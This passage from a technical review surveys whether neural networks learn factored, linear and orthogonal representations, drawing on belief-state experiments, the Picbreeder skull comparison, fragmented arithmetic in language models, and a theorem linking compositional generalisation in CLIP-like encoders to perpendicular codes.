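After training on one such loop, a linear readout recovered both agents' beliefs almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the agents swapped roles, readouts from the untrained network already reached at least 0.83. A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. The team therefore changed the beliefs directly:

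1. They found the directions in which the last layer encodes each agent's belief.
2. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and substituted it, leaving the belief about the other agent as it was.
3. They compared the network's next prediction with what an ideal predictor would say given the new pair of beliefs.

The substitution closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal new one. Substituting a mixture of the old and new beliefs produced suitably intermediate predictions, so the network had learned a general relationship between beliefs and predictions.

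This is good evidence that the separate beliefs affect the output. But the team made the change after the last transformer layer, so the experiment shows only how the final step uses the beliefs, not whether earlier layers keep the agents separate while computing them.

The method also failed for some agents. In two loops that included a different kind of automaton, the substitutions closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, but in the fourth they made the prediction worse than making no substitution. The team doesn't know why. The subspaces were also not always perpendicular. Across the loops, between 13% and 58% of one agent's subspace overlapped with those of the others.

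The difference in size between the factored and joint codes grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game of telephone, each agent passes its output to the next. A factored code needs 8 dimensions per agent, or 40 for five agents, while the joint code needs 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048. Many of these dimensions hardly vary, so 124 would account for 95% of the joint code's variance. The transformers matched the factored prediction to within one dimension for three, four and five agents.

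Hiding one agent's outputs removes this advantage. The observer then has to infer what the hidden agent did from the visible agent's behaviour, which links the two beliefs. In a process designed to show this, an ideal predictor needed 8 dimensions when it saw both agents and about 22 when it saw only one. The trained transformers needed 16 and 27 on average, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. This matters because agents in realistic environments rarely observe everything that links the parts of their world.

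### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that ordinary training produces well-separated representations, and propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate ways of counting bricks and apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the trees behind them. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation.

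Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users chose from 15 pictures at a time, and the site randomly altered the chosen pictures' networks to produce the next set. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

The team converted the skull's network into a standard layered form. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, until it drew the same skull. The two networks therefore gave practically the same answer to every possible input, and the team compared them in two ways:

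- **Activity.** They drew each unit's response to every pixel as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only in the output.
- **Weights.** They varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture.

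A rotated code can look disordered even when its factors are separate, so the team also examined other directions of activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. Two other pictures gave similar results.

The comparison shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar representations, but it is less informative about what training usually produces. The trained network was fitted to every pixel of a single picture, so it had no new cases to handle and little pressure to learn a general rule. The evolved network came from a process that may have favoured meaningful variation, because people kept choosing among altered versions of each picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this open-ended search matters more than the evolutionary algorithm, since evolving networks directly towards a fixed picture produced larger, more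 complicated networks.

They infer that large models might also behave well while relying on many overlapping shortcuts. This would matter most where training data are sparse, because a rule learned in one context might not apply in another. They accept that more data, a different architecture or a modified training method might reduce the problem.

### Tidy codes and untidy computations

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Shai and colleagues mainly measured what the network represents, whereas Kumar and colleagues are also concerned with how it computes. A network could store five beliefs in perpendicular subspaces and still update them using many disconnected special-case rules.

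Kumar and colleagues discuss a similar case, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network learned a readable representation of the board's state, but later analysis found that it worked out the state with many local rules, and apparently had no single rule for updating it. One local rule applied only when the latest move was on a particular square and two specific neighbouring squares were occupied.

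There is disagreement about what networks learn first during training. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that they usually find patchwork solutions first, and that there is little pressure to unify these once predictions are good enough. In the noise experiment, however, the transformer found the simple, separated code first and complicated it later. But that experiment measured the number of dimensions, and the number of separate mechanisms the network used can't be inferred from that.

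*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the skull study, shows that gradient descent can find more regular representations. A second network is trained to compress the main network's activity, and the main network is penalised for activity that is hard to compress. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular units.

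They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The test equations paired familiar numbers in new ways. With a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer fitted the training equations within 1,000 steps and eventually solved the new ones after about 79,000. Adding the compression penalty made solving the new ones about 12 times faster. The compression penalty favours regular activity, but it doesn't require a separate part for each factor.

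### Evidence from large language models

Most of the evidence for fracturing in large models comes from their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed at the same task with words. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Each language test had only three trials, and replacing words is harder because the new words have to fit the sentence.

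GPT-4 did not make GPT-3's counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have acquired a single way of counting, or it may have learned enough special cases. Behaviour alone can't show which is true. Even a mistake about geese wouldn't rule out a single counting mechanism, because the model could have one and fail to apply it to geese.

Studies of internal mechanisms more directly support the view that some computations are fragmented even when the answers are right. Researchers found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers, and that other language models do arithmetic with collections of rules that each apply only within a certain range. However, using several mechanisms for one sum isn't necessarily a defect.

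The evidence from language models is still preliminary. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, for the triangles and higher-dimensional equivalents that belief states form, and found 13 candidate groups of features. But features can form such a shape without encoding beliefs, so Levinson calls for further tests. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that language models can also form this geometry from the text in a prompt. Neither finding would establish the factored world hypothesis, because a joint code also has belief-state geometry.

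*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a linear readout can recover a feature from whether the model uses that feature to produce its output. A feature can be recoverable even if the model doesn't use it. Ehrlich and colleagues cite Pereira and Zuidema (2026), who studied transformers solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models represented the puzzle accurately at first, but their representations became less accurate as they reasoned. Restoring the earlier representation recovered some of their performance.

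Nobody knows the true hidden processes behind ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate how many dimensions each code should need in a language model trained on it. Ehrlich and colleagues think the crucial next step is to find a model's beliefs without this knowledge. Researchers could then change one belief inside a large model and check whether the predictions that depend on it change in every context while the others stay the same. A factored code with unified mechanisms should pass this test. The model would be fractured if the change worked for pencils but not for geese, and entangled if the change altered unrelated predictions.

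## Why recognising new combinations may require straight, perpendicular directions

Most of the studies so far start with a code that separates factors and test whether it helps with new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assume that simple readouts already recognise every factor in every combination, then work out what the code must look like. They prove that, under some strict conditions, the code must be abstract, with perpendicular directions for different factors.

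The argument concerns models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives an image and its caption similar codes. To check whether an image shows a cat, we can encode "a photo of a cat" and use the result as the weights of a linear readout. The same weights have to work whether the cat is on a sofa or on the moon, even though few training images show a cat on the moon.

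### Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors

Suppose each image shows a cat or a dog, either indoors or outdoors. The encoder is fixed, and two linear readouts, one for the animal and one for the place, learn from some of the four combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for each of the four combinations, there is some possible code that the readouts would label that way.
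- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts label all four correctly.
- Stability: the readouts give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from. If one training set leads to a 90% probability of "cat" for an image, the others must too.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no factors and to linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, which penalises giving the right answer a low probability. It defines the permitted training sets by one of two rules. With *k* factors, they are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets that contain one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single factor. With two factors, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. With ten, the first rule requires 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second only 11.

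If the readouts meet all three requirements, the code must satisfy two equations:

code(animal, place) = *u*(animal) + *v*(place)

(*u*(dog) − *u*(cat)) · (*v*(outdoors) − *v*(indoors)) = 0

The first equation is another way of writing the arithmetic of abstract codes from the first section. The second makes the step from cat to dog perpendicular to the step from indoors to outdoors.

### Where training puts the boundary

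Many straight lines could separate the cats from the dogs in the training images. The proof relies on an earlier result that a readout trained for long enough by gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the line with the widest margin, meaning the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. This line cuts the shortest segment between the two groups in half at right angles.

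Here are three codes with two latents each. The readout trains on the first three combinations and has never received the fourth.

| Code | Cat, indoors | Dog, indoors | Cat, outdoors | Dog, outdoors (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strongly tilted | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Slightly tilted | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.3, 1) | (0.7, 1) |

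In the square code, the shortest line from the dog to the cats runs from (1, 0) to (0, 0). The readout therefore learns the rule "dog if the first latent exceeds 0.5", which also classifies the unseen dog at (1, 1) correctly.

In the strongly tilted code, the indoor cat is still the nearest cat, so the boundary stays at 0.5, but the unseen dog is now at (−0.5, 1) and the readout calls it a cat. The code is still a sum of parts, since (1, 0) + (−1.5, 1) = (−0.5, 1). A linear readout could label all four combinations correctly with the rule "dog if the first latent plus 1.5 times the second exceeds 0.5". However, that rule separates cats from dogs by a gap of only about 0.55, while the training examples are separated by a gap of 1 along the first latent alone. Training therefore favours the rule that uses only the first latent, which mislabels the unseen dog.

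When the training set contains only one dog, the shortest line from it to the cats might end at either cat or somewhere between them. The proof compares this with a training set that contains only one cat, and requires both to produce the same readout. That is possible only if the shortest line joins a dog and a cat that are both indoors or both outdoors. The step from cat to dog must therefore be the same indoors and outdoors, which makes the code a sum. Moving from indoors to outdoors must also not change the animal readout's output, so that step runs parallel to the boundary and perpendicular to the step from cat to dog.

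### Correct answers need less than identical answers

Stability is the strictest requirement. Although the directions in the slightly tilted code are not perpendicular, the readouts for both factors label all four combinations correctly whichever three they learn from. But the boundary between cat and dog moves depending on which combination is left out of training. It is at 0.5 on the first latent without the outdoor dog and at 0.2 without the indoor cat. One readout would therefore label an image with a first latent of 0.3 a cat, and the other would label it a dog.

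The code doesn't have to be an exact sum either. If we move the outdoor dog in the square code from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), every answer is still correct. Exact sums and right angles are therefore necessary for identical answers, but the code can deviate somewhat and still give correct ones. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions of it.

They also prove the converse, that under the same conditions, a code that satisfies both equations makes the readouts correct and stable. But this doesn't guarantee that a network with perpendicular directions for familiar images will recognise new combinations, because the equations must also hold for the new images. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and doesn't cover how the encoder learned to place an outdoor dog. Montero's encoders, for example, misplaced new combinations even though their codes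 were well separated.

### How many factors can a code hold?

Divisibility alone sets a minimum number of latents. Three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two latents are not enough. In general, to recognise every combination, linear readouts need at least as many latents as factors. A CLIP model with 512 latents could therefore support at most 512 factors in this way.

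The number of values per factor doesn't affect the limit. For example, ten sizes can lie at positions 1 to 10 along a single line. If the readout for size *j* scores position *x* as 2*jx* − *j*², the correct size always gets the highest score.

Uselis and colleagues also optimised codes directly, without an encoder, to find how many latents ordinary training needs. The number was usually close to the minimum with the cross-entropy loss commonly used for classification, and often about twice as high with a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question.

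### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

The team then measured how closely existing encoders match this geometry. They tested more than two dozen versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different loss) and DINO, which learns from images without captions. The test images were dSprites with ten added colours, real photographs from MPI3D, and computer-generated animals from PUG-Animal, which vary in character, background, size and texture.

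The team estimated the part that belongs to "red" by averaging the codes of all the red images. They did the same for every other value, then checked how well the sums of these parts matched the actual codes. The comparison used only the directions that linear readouts rely on, rescaled so that none dominated. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained network.

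These percentages mean little on their own, because a code with no information about one of its two factors still scored 56% in one of the team's two-dimensional illustrations. The comparison with the untrained network is more informative.

The team measured angles by the average size of the cosine between directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel. The average was 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different factors and 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for values of the same factor. Training seems to make the directions for different factors more perpendicular, because their average was 0.32 in the untrained network. The small cosines alone would not show this, since two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of one CLIP model's code, would average only about 0.03.

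The team trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on another, unseen 10%. On all three datasets, encoders whose codes were closer to sums tended to have higher accuracy. The pattern held when the share of combinations used in training varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it weakened where accuracy was close to its maximum. It also held on ImageNet-AO, which contains unusual pairs of adjectives and nouns, with readouts taken from the models' own text encoders.

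Informativeness could explain part of this correlation. An encoder that captures a factor poorly is likely to score low on both accuracy and sums, and the team didn't adjust for this as the robot-finger study did. The training loss may also produce the geometry even when the model doesn't need to generalise. When the team optimised codes directly, often on every combination, the sums explained at least 70% of the variance in most settings.

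*Compositional by Design* goes beyond correlation by basing a training method on how CLIP and SigLIP 2 add representations of foreground and background. The method exceeded 90% accuracy on the hardest group of images in Waterbirds, a test of bird recognition against misleading backgrounds, although the training data contained no examples from that group. The method also trains on synthetic images, which may explain some of its success.

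### More images or more combinations?

An earlier study helps separate geometry from informativeness. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch on images with two labelled factors and controlled which combinations the training images included. One test used three digits and three colours, with each digit appearing in two of the colours during training. The networks were almost perfect on these pairs, but their accuracy at naming digits dropped by around 78% on new ones.

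Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. This test was extreme, because each value of one factor appeared with only one value of the other. If every 3 is red, a model can't learn from more red 3s whether the label "3" refers to the digit or the colour. MPI3D provides better evidence that extra images don't help, because they gave no benefit there even though each value appeared with two values of the other factor.

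Training on more combinations did help, and the table summarises how it changed the networks. The team measured how readable the factors were by training linear readouts on examples of every combination.

| Combinations in training | Readability of the factors | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Entangled |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | Sums and right angles begin to appear |
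| Over 75% | 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | Sums explain over 80% of the variance, and directions are nearly perpendicular |

The factors were already fully readable in the middle range, so better readability can't explain the later rise in accuracy. The improved geometry is a plausible explanation, although the greater variety of training images might have caused both the improved geometry and the rise in accuracy.

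Covering 75% of combinations is unrealistic for ordinary photographs. Even LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images, lacks most adjective-noun pairs. Readouts need far less coverage if the encoder already produces sums of independent parts. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough, or 20 out of 100 for two factors with ten values each. Their method calculates the parts by solving equations, so it doesn't need perpendicular directions. The same idea would correctly identify the outdoor dog in the strongly tilted code.

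When the team tried this method on pretrained encoders, it worked well only for some factors. CLIP did best with colour, and DINOv2 with properties such as shape, size and orientation. On every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one factor, but no encoder was perfect throughout.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic about scale. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, they found that increasing dataset and model size does help models generalise to new combinations, provided that training covers the range of tasks well enough. In both studies, more examples of the same few combinations can't make up for poor coverage.

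### Readouts with hidden layers

The theorem covers nonlinear readouts by treating everything before the readout's last linear layer as part of the encoder. The equations then apply to the last hidden layer, and the original code can have a different shape. Without this step, the theorem would not constrain the representation, because a sufficiently flexible readout could memorise the right answer for any code that keeps the images distinct.

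The 2025 study compared linear readouts with networks that had two hidden layers. The test images showed 14 irregular shapes in 14 colours, and these are the accuracies on unseen combinations:

| Frozen encoder | Linear, 25% of combinations in training | Nonlinear, 25% | Linear, 93% | Nonlinear, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
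| DINO, large transformer | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| CLIP, large transformer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The nonlinear readouts were usually better, by up to 12 percentage points when training covered most combinations. So some of the information that helps with new combinations is not arranged along straight directions. Policies often have hidden layers too, so even one that met all three requirements would not need an abstract code from its encoder.

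### A person on a cat

Uselis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a cat on a person, which is common, and one of a person on a cat, which is rare. Their theorem requires readouts for "person" and "cat" to work on both photographs, but it doesn't require the code to record which is on top. A sum of the two parts can't record this, because person + cat equals cat + person.

We could instead define one factor as the thing on top and another as the thing underneath. A sum could then distinguish the photographs, but it would have separate parts for "cat on top" and "cat underneath". The theorem doesn't require those parts to be similar, so a model might have to learn what a cat is twice.

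Matching colours to objects raises the same difficulty. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear readouts can recover which colour belongs to which object from CLIP's codes for images or text alone, but CLIP loses this information when it compares an image with a caption. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that CLIP's code for a scene is a sum of codes for its objects, but the rule that combines "red" and "square" into the code for a red square is too complicated for a small network to learn and doesn't extend to unseen objects. Models that handle unseen objects multiply the features instead of only adding them.

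Spatial relations seem to be harder still. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed a word in image captions and tested whether a readout could recover the new word from CLIP's text code. Compared with a simple record of which words were present, CLIP kept 94% of the signal for colours but only 19% for spatial relations. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) also cites a result that no shared space like CLIP's can represent spatial relations together with any one of content, negation, or which attribute belongs to which object. A robot that has to put one block on top of another needs information about spatial relations, but a code could satisfy both of the theorem's equations for colour and shape without containing it.
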